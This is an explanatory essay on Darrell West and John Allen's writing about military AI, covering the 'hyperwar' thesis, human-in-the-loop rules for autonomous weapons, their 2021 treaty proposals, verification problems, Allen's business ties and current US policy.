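# Darrell West and John Allen on military AI, autonomous weapons and competition with China

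## Who are Darrell West and John Allen, and what did they publish on military AI?

Darrell West, an American political scientist, and John Allen, a retired US Marine general, wrote about artificial intelligence (AI) and public policy at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. From 2017, Allen and the AI entrepreneur Amir Husain argued that machines would soon make most combat decisions, at speeds no person could match. They called this kind of fighting "hyperwar", an existing term. West and Allen then included the idea in a 2018 Brookings report, a 2020 book and a 2021 article that called for treaties on military AI.

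Allen and Husain, without West, wrote the two magazine articles that set out hyperwar. Both appeared outside Brookings, in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute. West and Allen's joint work is mostly about civilian uses of AI, apart from the treaty article.

### The three authors

West came to AI through the study of government, having held a chair in political science and public policy at Brown University before he joined Brookings. His Brookings staff page, *Darrell West*, lists AI, robotics and the future of work as his research fields. One day after the 2018 report came out, he testified to a congressional committee and gave his posts as vice president of Governance Studies and director of the Center for Technology Innovation (West, 2018, *How the Innovation Economy Leads to Growth*). He later told the interviewer Andy Fitch that the United States needed policy changes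 to "keep humans in charge of artificial intelligence."

Allen commanded NATO's force in Afghanistan, served as deputy commander of U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, and then became President Obama's envoy to the coalition against the Islamic State group. He shares five AI-related patents and advises several technology start-ups, according to the Hertog Foundation's *John R. Allen*. He became president of Brookings in 2017. He resigned in June 2022 amid a federal investigation into whether he had illegally lobbied for Qatar, which he denied, according to the Associated Press's *Brookings president resigns amid FBI probe on secret lobbying for Qatar* (Suderman and Mustian, 2022). The Justice Department closed the inquiry without charges in January 2023, Suderman and Mustian later reported, citing his lawyer and a law enforcement official.

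Husain founded SparkCognition, an AI company in Austin, Texas, and was its chief executive while he and Allen were writing about hyperwar. He described how their partnership began in an interview for C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017). Husain had worked for years on software that attacks and defends computer networks without human direction, and Allen had been thinking about machine autonomy as a strategist. They met, found they were worrying about the same thing, and began working on it together.

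### The terms they use

Much of the argument over hyperwar is about the OODA loop, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that each side in a fight repeats. On a warship under air attack, for example, a radar operator sees a fast-moving dot (observe). The crew compares its speed and course with those of airliners and concludes that it is a missile (orient). The captain chooses to shoot (decide), and the crew launches an interceptor (act). The crew then checks the radar to see whether it hit, and the cycle starts over. Husain, writing in 2021 for the National Defense University's NDU Press, noted that people now apply the same cycle to commerce and engineering.

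With a *human in the loop*, a weapon cannot strike until a person approves. For example, if a drone's software classes a truck as a rocket launcher, the drone sends the picture to an operator and does not fire if the operator does nothing.

With a *human on the loop*, by contrast, the weapon can act by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A gun on the warship fires on incoming missiles unless a sailor at a console switches it off.

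A *lethal autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without further human decision once it is activated. For example, a unit might launch a drone toward the front, where it searches for tanks and dives on the first one it recognizes. A weapon with a human on the loop can also fall under this definition, because it still selects and attacks targets unless the person watching intervenes.

The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, reported that designers of new weapons still required a human to approve the strike, but that only minor modifications would let the same weapons act without that approval. Whether a person decides is therefore largely a matter of policy, so West and Allen's views on human control matter as much as their forecasts about technology.

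### The texts, from 2017 to 2021

Allen and Husain published "On Hyperwar" in *Proceedings* in July 2017. They illustrated hyperwar with imagined battle scenes and compared it to cavalry, the rifled musket and the Blitzkrieg as a change big enough to make commanders rethink war itself. Other writers still use the article's definition of hyperwar, in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop. The American Security Project, a think tank, quotes the definition in full.

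West joined Allen for the April 2018 Brookings report *How artificial intelligence is transforming the world*. West and Allen (2018) wrote for policymakers who knew little about AI, and they covered finance, health care, criminal justice, transportation and smart cities as well as national security. They give hyperwar only a few paragraphs and present it as a newly coined term, disclosing only in the footnotes that Allen was one of the people behind it. In their own joint writing, Husain and Allen were more careful about the word's age, saying that it was not new and that in the Second World War it had referred to the global reach of the fighting and its many simultaneous theaters.

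None of the report's nine closing recommendations deals directly with weapons. In the eighth, West and Allen call for human oversight and control of AI, but they discuss it using civilian examples, such as a survey of 1.3 million people about who a runaway self-driving car should spare. They give their military advice in the body of the report, where they urge the United States to prepare for hyperwar because China, Russia and others are spending heavily on AI.

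Four months later Allen and Husain published a second article in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Proceedings*, *AI Will Change the Balance of Power*. They argued that the number of soldiers a country can field will matter less once machines can do soldiers' work. Small, rich states would gain, and so would insurgents who can buy cheap drones. Large powers could make old aircraft autonomous instead of building new fleets, and Allen and Husain cited China's conversion of jets from the 1950s and 1960s. They also expected more precise weapons to reduce civilian deaths, but conceded that this might make it easier for leaders to win support for wars. Taiwan's defense ministry printed a Chinese translation of the article in July 2019 (Allen and Husain, 2019).

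*Hyperwar* is a 170-page essay collection that Husain put together with other contributors and published through SparkCognition Press, his own company's imprint. The essay by Husain and Allen restates the redefinition and describes the advantages they expected from it, including command and control (the people, procedures and systems through which commanders direct forces) that works without fatigue and can handle a practically unlimited number of decisions.

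Brookings published West and Allen's book *Turning Point*, a general guide to AI policy, on July 28, 2020. They didn't make war their main subject again until March 2021, when they wrote *It is time to negotiate global treaties on artificial intelligence*. In it, they asked governments to agree on limits for military AI, including a rule that people make the final decision to strike. This time they credited hyperwar to Husain and Allen in the text itself.

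Allen and Husain continued their hyperwar partnership without West. In December 2021 they spoke to a Defense Department program and pressed for early adoption of AI. The session was published as Allen and Husain (2021), *AI Will Change War*.

### *Turning Point* and its reviewers

One of the nine chapters in *Turning Point* covers defense, according to the table of contents in Perlego's online edition. The others cover subjects such as health care, education, e-commerce and the public backlash against technology. Brookings' list of the book's main recommendations includes outside audits for bias and insurance against AI risks, but nothing on military AI.

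Thomas Hemphill reviewed the book for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. By his one-paragraph account of the defense chapter, West and Allen argue that AI will dramatically change the speed of war. They treat the ethics of giving up human control over weapons as unresolved, and weigh that problem against the gains they expect in military and political decision-making, readiness and performance in battle. They describe Chinese and Russian investment in robotics and autonomous systems as a growing danger to the United States. They recommend more money for AI in defense, more people with technical training, wider digital literacy, better cybersecurity, and stronger controls on technology transfer and exports. Hemphill mentions no proposal for treaties in the chapter, and West and Allen called for them eight months after the book came out.

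The chapter also covers the dangers of military AI. In their later treaty article, Allen and West recalled that the book had warned of drone swarms overwhelming aircraft carriers, AI-guided nuclear weapons, and hypersonic missiles that launch automatically when satellite sensors detect threatening moves by an adversary.

Hemphill thought the book well researched. West and Allen also cover China and the European Union, but he concentrated on U.S. policymaking, and his objections are about domestic issues. He complained that West and Allen do not discuss the technology industry's economic power and political influence, and he doubted that ethics boards inside companies would be more than advisory. He summarized the defense chapter without disputing any of it, though near the end he raised a general question about how far Americans should trust AI with life-and-death decisions when errors and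 hacking are so common.

Other notices were friendly. An August 2020 *Forbes* headline called the book an "excellent introduction" to AI policy. Brookings collected endorsements from the journalist Jake Tapper, the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Oren Etzioni, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. Etzioni mentioned warfare, but Work named business, health and transportation and referred to the rest, including defense, only as "other sectors." No reviewer seems to have examined the defense chapter critically, so the praise for *Turning Point* is weak evidence that its claims about war are right.

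### Allen's interest in the subject

SparkCognition announced Allen's appointment to its board on June 21, 2016, WashingtonExec reported, about a year before he and the company's chief executive, Husain, published "On Hyperwar." The author note to the 2018 article in *Proceedings* lists Allen's board seat and Husain's position. A note at the end of the Brookings report of the same year discloses that Allen sat on SparkCognition's board and advised a second company, Amida Technology, and that both companies worked in fields the report discusses. It also discloses that Amazon paid for the work.

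The tie to defense business later grew closer. In May 2020 SparkCognition set up a subsidiary to sell AI to government and the military, and Edwards (2020), in *SparkCognition Launches Government-Focused AI Subsidiary With DoD Vets as Board Members*, listed Allen, Husain and Robert Work among its directors. Two months later *Turning Point* appeared with an endorsement from Work, whom Brookings identified only by his old Pentagon title. West and Allen opened their 2021 treaty article by quoting Work's call for much larger AI budgets, which he made as vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body. The article's text does not mention that Work and Allen had joined the subsidiary's board.

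Husain's advice to the government also overlapped with his company's products. When C4ISRNET asked him in 2017 what Washington should fund, his list included natural language understanding and predictive maintenance. SparkCognition had DeepNLP for processing language and SparkPredict for forecasting when machines will fail. The hyperwar thesis may still be true, but his commercial interest is a reason to look for support from people who do not sell military AI, particularly for the claim that a country that adopts the technology slowly will lose.

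Allen's seat at SparkCognition seems to have drawn no published criticism, so Brookings has no reply on record. The naval blogger CDR Salamander attacked Allen and Brookings over foreign influence and funding in *A General's Progress* in June 2022, but he never mentioned SparkCognition. He argued more generally that readers need to know who pays for a think tank and whom its leaders have worked for.

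Brookings (2022) said that its independence policies keep financial supporters from influencing research findings, which applies to donors such as Amazon more than to a president's outside directorships. Brookings' *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2025) requires employees to get written approval before holding a "Material Interest" in an outside party that could conflict with their Brookings duties, and it has a separate section on disclosing outside activities. This version dates from three years after Allen left.

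## What is hyperwar, and would faster decisions win wars?

Husain and Allen used "hyperwar" to refer to the speed of fighting and the number of things a force can do at once. In the Second World War, the word referred to how widely the fighting had spread. In a hyperwar, people would make almost none of the decisions in the OODA loop, so each cycle would take almost no time. People would still set the broad aims, but machines would plan the mission, carry it out and adjust it, making thousands of smaller decisions without human approval.

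Allen also claimed that the side that decides faster generally wins. That is plausible for cyberattacks and missile defense, where the action itself takes seconds or less. It is much weaker for whole wars, because troops and supplies still move slowly and many of the hardest decisions are slow for reasons other than a lack of computing power.

### Four advantages over human forces

Commanders and their staffs can make only so many decisions before they slow down or need sleep. Software does not tire, and an army can copy it. If one program can direct a squadron of drones competently, a thousand copies on cheap computers can direct a thousand squadrons. Husain and Allen called this "infinite, distributed" command and control, and applied it to both tactical and strategic decisions.

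Husain and Allen also expected near-perfect coordination. A small force can beat a larger one if it is stronger at one place for long enough. To do this, its staff has to find the place, work out how the enemy might reinforce it, choose targets, plan routes that avoid return fire and get every unit there on time. They thought machines could do all this at once for a large group of sensors and weapons, which would gather, strike and scatter before enemy reinforcements arrived. Enough of these attacks could neutralize a much bigger army.

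Husain and Allen argued that robots would simplify logistics, because they need no food, clothing or medical evacuation. Robots would need only energy and ammunition, so a larger share of the force could fight. But energy and ammunition are a heavy load. Fuel and tank shells were two of Allen's examples when he described AI-planned resupply in a Brookings podcast interview, *Will artificial intelligence lead to utopia or dystopia?* (2020). Husain and Allen also wanted drones to make decisions on board, since a remotely piloted aircraft depends on a radio link that adds delay and that an enemy can jam.

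The last advantage is instant adaptation of the mission. Suppose twenty drones set out to find a radar and the defenders shoot down six. The other fourteen divide up the search area again and continue without reporting back for orders. Husain and Allen expected swarm algorithms to let a group that has lost members finish its task this way.

Writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in August 2018, Allen and Husain listed six consequences. Three were gains for small rich states, insurgents, and large powers with aging fleets. They also expected nuclear-armed regional powers to act more freely against rivals while staying below the nuclear threshold. They expected privacy to collapse in many parts of the world as intelligence services collected and automatically analyzed more data in peacetime. The sixth was that wars may become "easier to sell" once weapons are precise and most of the losses are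 machines.

Few of these six depend on speed. A drone or a refitted jet from the 1960s matters because it is cheap and puts no pilot at risk, even if it decides no faster than a person would. The evidence for some of the six was also weak. As evidence about insurgents, Allen and Husain cited an attack by thirteen drones on Russian bases in Syria, which the Russians defeated with antiaircraft guns and electronic warfare. Allen and Husain worried about a larger attack with better software.

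### The study of tired judges

To support their claim that tired people decide badly, Husain and Allen wrote that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had shown that a lack of glucose could cause judges to decide appeals incorrectly. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), not Kahneman, ran the study. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, they analyzed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on parole requests. Kahneman edited the paper for the journal and then popularized it in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, according to Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*.

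The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. The rate returned to about 65% after a meal break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that making repeated decisions had tired the judges. They recorded breaks but did not measure blood sugar. They mentioned glucose as one way a break might help, along with rest and a better mood. They did not show that any particular ruling was wrong.

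Other researchers soon offered different explanations. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed court staff and found that the panels usually heard prisoners without lawyers at the end of a session, and those prisoners win less often. Danziger and colleagues replied that their result held after they accounted for lawyers, but Chatziathanasiou pointed out that they did not report whether the effect had shrunk.

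In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) simulated a judge who never gets tired. In the original data, favorable rulings took about 7.4 minutes and unfavorable ones 5.2, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will tend to end the session with refusals. The simulated judge showed this pattern, and Glöckner concluded that the original study had overestimated the effect.

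Chatziathanasiou warned against using the study to argue for AI in courts, and the same caution applies to armies. People do get tired, so Husain and Allen's general point still holds. But the study can't show how often tired officers choose wrongly, or whether software with the same information would choose better.

### How the claim changed

In 2017 Husain told C4ISRNET that AI would "shrink the OODA cycle to nothingness", making it almost impossible to keep humans in the loop in most places. He also warned that reducing human control too much, too soon would compromise safety and transparency, while keeping too much would leave a force vulnerable to a faster enemy.

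By August 2018, Allen and Husain attributed hyperwar's speed almost equally to AI that analyzes intelligence and AI that supports commanders' decisions. People might still make the decisions and control the weapons, but the decision cycle would be faster because information would arrive sooner and be better organized.

In his 2020 interview, Allen combined the two versions. He defined hyperwar as conflict so fast that having a human in the loop puts a side at a disadvantage. He also said the military should pick future commanders early in their careers and train them to be comfortable accepting courses of action that AI proposes, at speeds earlier commanders never faced.

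He gave an even broader definition at a Defense Department speaker session in December 2021, describing hyperwar as the acceleration of conflict through advancing technologies. That definition would also cover wars sped up by the railway and the radio. According to the session's published summary, Allen and Husain also expected American speed to force opponents to close their own OODA loops to zero, "leading to a moral collapse."

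The later versions are easier to defend but less new, since armies have long tried to decide faster than their enemies. And if a commander still has to think, the cycle can't be nearly instantaneous.

### A worked example

In an example with invented timings, an artillery unit takes 200 seconds to find a rocket launcher, identify it, decide to fire and hit it. The unit then gets AI that observes and orients 20 times faster. Later it lets the AI decide as well, also 20 times faster.

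| Step | People only | AI observes and orients | AI also decides |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Observe | 40 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| Orient | 60 s | 3 s | 3 s |
| Decide | 60 s | 60 s | 3 s |
| Act | 40 s | 40 s | 40 s |
| **Total** | **200 s** | **105 s** | **48 s** |

With a person still making the decision, the cycle falls from 200 seconds to 105. That saves the unit 95 of a possible 152 seconds, so more than 60% of the gain comes without removing the human. This favors the 2018 version of the claim.

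But the person's decision now takes 60 of the remaining 105 seconds. A unit under fire will notice that automating it would cut the remaining time by more than half. Decision support can therefore create pressure for the fuller automation that Allen and Husain described in 2017.

After that, faster software can save little more time. Loading, aiming and the flight of the shell take 40 of the final 48 seconds, so the cycle would still last 40 seconds even if the software took no time.

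"Near-instantaneous" is plausible where acting takes almost no time. A cyberattack is itself a computation, so a human decision can take up nearly the whole cycle. Luisa Rodriguez, summarizing her interview with the military analyst Paul Scharre, noted that cyberwarfare already moves at machine speed, whereas logistics constrain physical war.

Faster decisions can help in missile defense, though an interceptor still needs time to fly. The incoming missile may leave only seconds to decide, and the choice is narrow. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, observed that the US Navy's Aegis system can already outperform human operators in some ways, though only in specific domains.

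Faster decisions would save little time in most land and sea operations. If a tank battalion needs six hours to reach a river, cutting the time it takes to decide to send it from ten minutes to one second shortens the whole operation by less than 3%.

### Does the faster side win?

"Warfare is a time competitive process," Allen said in the 2020 interview. He argued, without naming any battles as examples, that the side that decides and acts faster will generally win, often regardless of the size of the armies.

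Four months later, while Allen was still its president, Brookings published Goldfarb and Lindsay's essay *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), which questioned the idea. The essay divided a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, which correspond to the four steps of the OODA loop. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a tank. Judgment means deciding what matters and how much. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which increases the demand for judgment, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter.

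Suppose an AI system reports an 80% chance that a building next to a school holds an enemy command post. Someone has to decide whether 80% is enough to justify a strike. If the system produces a hundred such reports an hour, its commanders have to make that judgment for each one.

Goldfarb and Lindsay expected automation to work best where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics and administration. Strategy and command usually lack both. They saw particular danger where the goal is clear but the data are poor, because a weapon will still pursue its target and may hit civilians or friendly troops.

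Opponents also adapt. If AI becomes good at finding one kind of target, they can change tactics, corrupt the data or go after the other side's political will. Goldfarb and Lindsay concluded that AI could make wars longer and less decisive, an argument they developed in their 2022 journal article, *Prediction and Judgment*. A passage reprinted by the website OODA Loop describes AI's overall effect on decision-making as "indeterminate."

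Allen and Husain have a good reply, because they too leave the broad aims to people. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that when a commander can specify a judgment in advance, one human decision can govern many automated ones. An example is a rule to intercept anything that approaches a ship above a certain speed. The reply is convincing for a ship in open water but much less so for a city, where the commander can't list every situation in advance.

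Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, rejected AI command altogether. They argued that machine learning is inductive, generalizing from past cases, while command requires abduction, or finding the best explanation for a puzzling situation. For example, a commander might find a vital bridge undefended. In most past cases the enemy may have been retreating, but the commander has to consider whether this enemy is setting a trap. Hunter and Bowen held that no amount of data or computing power would make machine learning capable of abduction.

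Allen and Husain could counter with the AI that beat a human F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight in August 2020. That result is limited evidence, though, and Hunter and Bowen mention Goldfarb and Lindsay's objection that the program had grown so used to complex opponents that a simpler threat fooled it.

A stronger reply is that Hunter and Bowen were writing about the narrow machine learning of 2022 and 2023. General-purpose models have since become much better at unfamiliar problems, and it now looks doubtful that the limit they described is beyond any amount of computing power. Tests of particular models can also go out of date. Military Strategy Magazine reported that in experiments at the US Army War College, language models lacked reliable calculation, real geospatial reasoning and dependable long-term memory, but newer models calculate far better. Such progress weakens Goldfarb and Lindsay's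 argument less, because even an excellent model depends on data that an enemy can tamper with.

Simonetti and Tripodi were more worried about what speed would do to the chain of command. They expected AI to speed up observing, orienting and acting while a person kept control of the decision. But if political leaders can see the whole battlefield live, they may start giving orders to individual units. The German 7th Panzer Division chose its own way through France in 1940, whereas the entire chain of command watched the US 1st Marine Division advance into Iraq in 2003. Simonetti and Tripodi feared that leaders would treat AI as an oracle, bypass their experienced staff and find preventive war more attractive because it seemed free of risk.

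Allen's training proposal addresses part of this, since officers used to working with AI may need less direction from above. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* expresses similar hope that Western militaries' tradition of decentralized command leaves them well placed to use the technology. The point about preventive war needs little reply, because Allen and Husain had themselves warned in 2018 that leaders might find some campaigns easier to justify.

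Copying command as software has another problem. The Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy's Complaint* raises the possibility that if commanders at every level rely on AI, the army will have centralized its decisions in an imperfect model. Every copy of the program may then make the same mistake at once, instead of the varied mistakes that individual officers would make.

Scharre worried that both sides could lose control. He compared the risk to stock markets, where trading programs can react to each other and crash prices before anyone can step in. After the 2010 crash, exchanges introduced circuit breakers that halt trading in a stock when its price moves too sharply, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. Scharre's 2018 article for CNAS pointed out that battlefields have no such fail-safe. He called the military equivalent of such a crash a "flash war," and told 80,000 Hours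 that these interactions could escalate in ways people would struggle to control.

Husain answered in 2017 that people would still choose whether to start hostilities. That does not cover a case in which deployed machines on opposing sides begin shooting at each other before any leader has decided to fight. Allen and Husain could more usefully reply that a country that slows its own machines may lose to one that does not. This is a real problem for Scharre, because a stock exchange can halt every trader at once but no one can halt two armies that way. It also means each side can be right to want more speed even though both end up less safe.

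### Who took up the idea

The term spread quickly among people who work on American defense. MeriTalk (2018) linked it to a NATO report and a defense conference in San Diego, where panelists agreed that the United States had to keep up with other countries on AI. Allen had led the committee behind the NATO report, so the report was not independent support. The U.S. Naval Institute's magazine ran a piece in 2019 on how a secretary of defense would lead in "the Hyperwar Era" (U.S. Naval Institute), and Simonetti and Tripodi cited Allen and Husain in a Marine Corps University journal. The American Security Project adopted the definition and added that whoever reaches "the best decisions first" wins. This is a safer claim than Allen's because it requires decisions to be good as well as fast.

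Some still defend the premise. Watson (2026) argued in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* that AI creates an advantage by speeding up decisions, and that the ability to integrate information becomes more decisive than the missile or drone itself.

The war in Ukraine offers some indirect evidence. Gallitelli (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* that Russian and Ukrainian forces are racing to speed up targeting and battlefield analysis with AI. But the war was by then in its fourth year, and faster targeting had not brought either side victory. This fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's forecast of long, indecisive wars only loosely, because two sides that speed up together may cancel out each other's advantage. A proper test would compare how quickly each side hits a target after spotting it, and check which side won those engagements.

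According to the Modern War Institute, the US Army has concluded from the war in Ukraine that decentralized command will remain valuable and that future commanders will use AI to inform every decision. If the Army is right, the war supports Allen's 2020 description, in which trained officers decide quickly using AI advice, more than the 2017 definition of hyperwar.

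## Do West and Allen want humans to control autonomous weapons?

West and Allen want humans to control autonomous weapons, but mainly under a rule that every major military accepts. In March 2021 they asked for treaties under which people make the final decision on missile launches, drone attacks and large military actions. They did not say whether the United States should follow that rule alone if China and Russia refused it, and Allen's other remarks suggest he was unsure.

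Allen and West's proposal would be hard to enforce. If waiting for a human decision loses battles, every country has a reason to cheat, and inspectors would struggle to find the software that makes cheating possible. Their answer was to bring rivals into an agreement early, which may make a treaty easier to reach but would not help inspectors detect violations.

### From 2018 to 2020

In 2018 West and Allen treated human control as a question of competitiveness. They expected commanders to delegate routine decisions to AI and, in special circumstances, key decisions as well. They wrote that where Western countries placed humans in the loop would determine whether those countries could compete in hyperwar, but they did not say where that should be. They thought that China and Russia were much less troubled by the ethics, and that the United States should therefore at least prepare to defend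 itself against autonomous weapons.

West and Allen's nine recommendations do not settle whether they want humans to control autonomous weapons. They asked for better access to data, more government money for research, digital education, a federal advisory committee, cooperation with states and cities, regulation of broad objectives, action on bias, human oversight, and penalties for malicious use along with better cybersecurity.

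West and Allen borrowed from proposals for civilian AI for their recommendation on oversight. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni wanted AI to obey the laws that bind people, disclose that it is not human and keep confidential information private. The engineering body IEEE wanted designers to program widely accepted norms into AI. West and Allen also presented the survey about runaway cars as a way to automate ethical decisions.

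Three years later they wrote that good judgment cannot be automated and that AI cannot incorporate the necessary ethical principles. They did not explain the change, but it was possibly because designers can list most of the choices a crashing car might face, but not those in a battle for a city. The 2021 claim is very broad, and newer models handle ethical questions much better than those of 2021. Accountability is a stronger reason for human control, because courts cannot try a program as they can an officer.

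In the July 2020 Brookings podcast, Allen imagined a "firewall" with combat power on one side and medicine, maintenance, supply and traffic management on the other. He saw little dispute about AI on the noncombat side. For instance, an aircraft might detect a failing part in flight, so that mechanics have the replacement and the right manual pages ready when the plane lands. The interviewer, Benjamin Wittes, suggested that giving up lethal autonomous weapons forever would barely change AI's effect on the US military, and Allen agreed.

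The firewall works well for engine parts but less well for intelligence. Allen later listed intelligence analysis among the uses that require no debate about lethal force. But suppose software reviews drone video of 500 trucks and marks one as a rocket launcher. An officer looks at that truck and approves the strike. A person is in the loop, but the software selected the truck, and a rule about who approves the strike doesn't cover that selection.

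### The six treaty principles

Allen and West gave each of their principles only a few sentences, leaving most of the practical detail to negotiators.

West and Allen wanted militaries that use AI in their decisions to respect human rights, protect civilians and be accountable. To comply, a military would probably need to review the legality of each system, estimate civilian harm before a strike, and name a commander who is responsible for the result.

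Keeping humans in the loop would mean that an operator approves each attack. The rule would also have to give the operator enough information and time to refuse. Otherwise, someone who clicked "yes" a hundred times an hour would satisfy it. Allen and West's reference to "missile launches" could also cover a warship's interceptors, which may have only seconds to fire, so a workable treaty would probably exempt defenses against incoming missiles.

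They proposed a norm against using AI in the operational command and control of nuclear weapons. They worried about systems that launch on warning of an attack, since nobody fully knows what an AI system has learned from its training data. The norm's wording covers more than the launch decision. It arguably includes software that interprets satellite warnings, because a false alarm could push a president toward launching even if no machine gives the order.

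Under the infrastructure principle, countries would agree not to steal vital commercial data or disrupt power grids, broadband, financial networks or medical facilities. This would cover ordinary hacking as well as AI. Allen and West recognized that countries would first need a common definition of critical infrastructure. Countries would also need a way to identify attackers. The promise covers only "unprovoked" attacks, a large loophole because attackers usually say they were provoked.

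The fifth principle is openness about safety testing. For example, a country might publish how often its drones mistake a bus for an armored vehicle in fog. Militaries would probably share their test methods more readily than their failure rates, because an enemy could use those rates to work out how to fool their weapons.

Finally, Allen and West wanted oversight through expert meetings, technical assistance, exchanges of information and periodic site inspections. This is in some tension with their 2018 advice that governments should regulate AI's broad objectives instead of trying to open its "black boxes." That advice was about domestic regulation, but inspectors may have to examine how a weapon's AI works to check whether it really waits for approval.

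### Allen's fallback

Allen answered questions about war a month after the treaty article, in a webinar published as Brookings' *Policymaking and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He said he did not advocate removing the human, and that the United States wanted a human in the loop and so was not producing fully autonomous battlefield systems. He left open whether the United States should ever produce them. He expected Russia to field autonomous armored vehicles without the same restraint.

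Allen then suggested limiting how many autonomous weapons countries build and where they put them. He also suggested geofencing, which here means programming a weapon not to attack certain targets. Geofencing only makes sense if autonomous weapons exist and are allowed to attack other targets, so it is a weaker rule than the one he and West had proposed in March. It looks like a fallback in case countries build the weapons anyway.

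Husain and Allen predicted that hyperwar would probably change where the human sits in the loop and what that person decides. This was a forecast, not a recommendation, and Allen's webinar answers suggest that he disliked the change he expected.

West's view is harder to establish because the webinar's moderator put his questions about warfare to Allen. The joint texts are therefore the best guide to what West thinks. The March 2021 article seems to be West's last substantial statement on military AI, and it is unclear whether the war in Ukraine or newer AI models have changed his mind.

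### Why a country might cheat

Allen's theory of war makes his treaty harder to keep. He said that the faster side usually wins and that keeping a human in the loop slows a side down. A country that believed this would want its rivals to obey the treaty while it secretly broke it.

Suppose secretly removing the human is worth 10 points to a country, and getting caught costs it 30 because its rivals retaliate. (These numbers are invented.) If inspectors catch 5% of cheats, the expected value of cheating is

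0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 8 points.

Cheating pays, and it keeps paying until the chance of getting caught reaches 25%. Now suppose that speed matters less, so that removing the human is worth only 1 point:

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 30 = −0.55 points.

The same weak inspections are now enough to deter cheating. The treaty's prospects therefore depend heavily on how much a military loses by waiting for a human decision. At the webinar Allen said that a person slows the process "slightly." Even a slight delay could be decisive in missile defense or a cyberattack, but a minute's review before a planned strike on a building usually makes little difference. Countries would have less reason to break a treaty that covered planned strikes and left out missile defense.

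This makes the human-in-the-loop rule more realistic than it first appears. It also means Allen's support for the treaty is easiest to defend where his argument for speed is weakest.

### Could inspectors catch it?

Inspectors can count warships and missile silos, but a drone that waits for human approval can look identical to one that doesn't. The two may differ only by a small change in software, so an army could show inspectors a compliant drone and load a different program after they leave. It would also be reluctant to show them the full code, because that could reveal how to defeat the weapon.

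The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in 2013. Militaries would keep electronic records of each use of force, including evidence that a person was in control. They would give a treaty body a short cryptographic code calculated from each record. If investigators later asked about a suspicious strike, they could use the code to check whether anyone had altered the record since.

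This would let investigators check a strike without seeing all the weapon's software. But a country could forge a record before sealing it, or leave the strike out. The records would also not show whether a country had autonomous software ready to install when a war began, which is when it would be most tempted to cheat.

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, in a 2022 report on AI and arms control, suggested focusing on what inspectors can observe, such as a weapon's physical characteristics. A treaty might, for example, ban armed drones that have no radio link to an operator. The link would prove that a person could take part, but it wouldn't prove that anyone did. Inspectors could also observe whether a country kept to Allen's limits on production and location, at least for large weapons such as armored vehicles. Those limits would work badly for small drones, which many workshops can build.

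Allen and West's main proposal was to negotiate early and to include China and Russia. Otherwise, they wrote, democracies would restrain themselves while their adversaries did not. They're probably right that talks are easier before factories, budgets and officers depend on a weapon. But it is hard to write rules for weapons that nobody has seen in use, and a country that expects to lead in them has a reason to delay.

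The treaties that Allen and West cited as precedents are also mixed evidence. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then ran a large secret program, which the treaty had no inspection system to expose. The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 ban on antipersonnel landmines.

### A full ban or no binding rule

Supporters of a full ban argue that a machine should not decide to kill a person, and that it may be unclear who is responsible when it kills the wrong person. They also worry that cheap autonomous weapons will spread to terrorists. Pope Leo XIV and many humanitarian groups want governments to act before the weapons become too common to regulate easily, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Allen and West make a similar argument about timing.

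Their human-in-the-loop rule would amount to a ban on most lethal autonomous weapons, since a weapon that needs human approval for each attack is not autonomous. A ban therefore has the same verification problem. It would be simpler to explain than a rule about "appropriate" human involvement, but compliance would be no easier to check.

Opponents of any binding rule can argue that the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians, whichever weapon an army uses, and that an unverifiable treaty would restrain only honest countries. And if autonomous weapons turn out to be more accurate than soldiers, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

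A similar competitive argument came up in the United States in early 2026. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic wanted the military to promise not to use its Claude model in weapons that identify and fire on targets without human input. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) reports that the Pentagon believed it needed the most capable AI without such guardrails to stay ahead of competitors.

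The difficulty of verification is a good reason for a country not to rely on a treaty for its security, but a weaker reason to have no treaty at all. Outsiders often can't verify that an army obeys the existing laws of war either, yet those laws still affect how armies train and increase the consequences of abuses that are exposed.

### US policy and the Geneva talks

US policy does not require a human in the loop. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon updated in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and a review process for autonomous weapons. The phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). An officer could arguably meet the standard by deciding to send a drone to hunt tanks in a certain area, without approving each target.

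In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft legislation that would specify what the phrase requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The military would keep records of how each system selected its targets, and a new database would collect failures and near misses. These requirements describe a human on the loop, which is less human control than Allen and West asked for. The committee also largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology.

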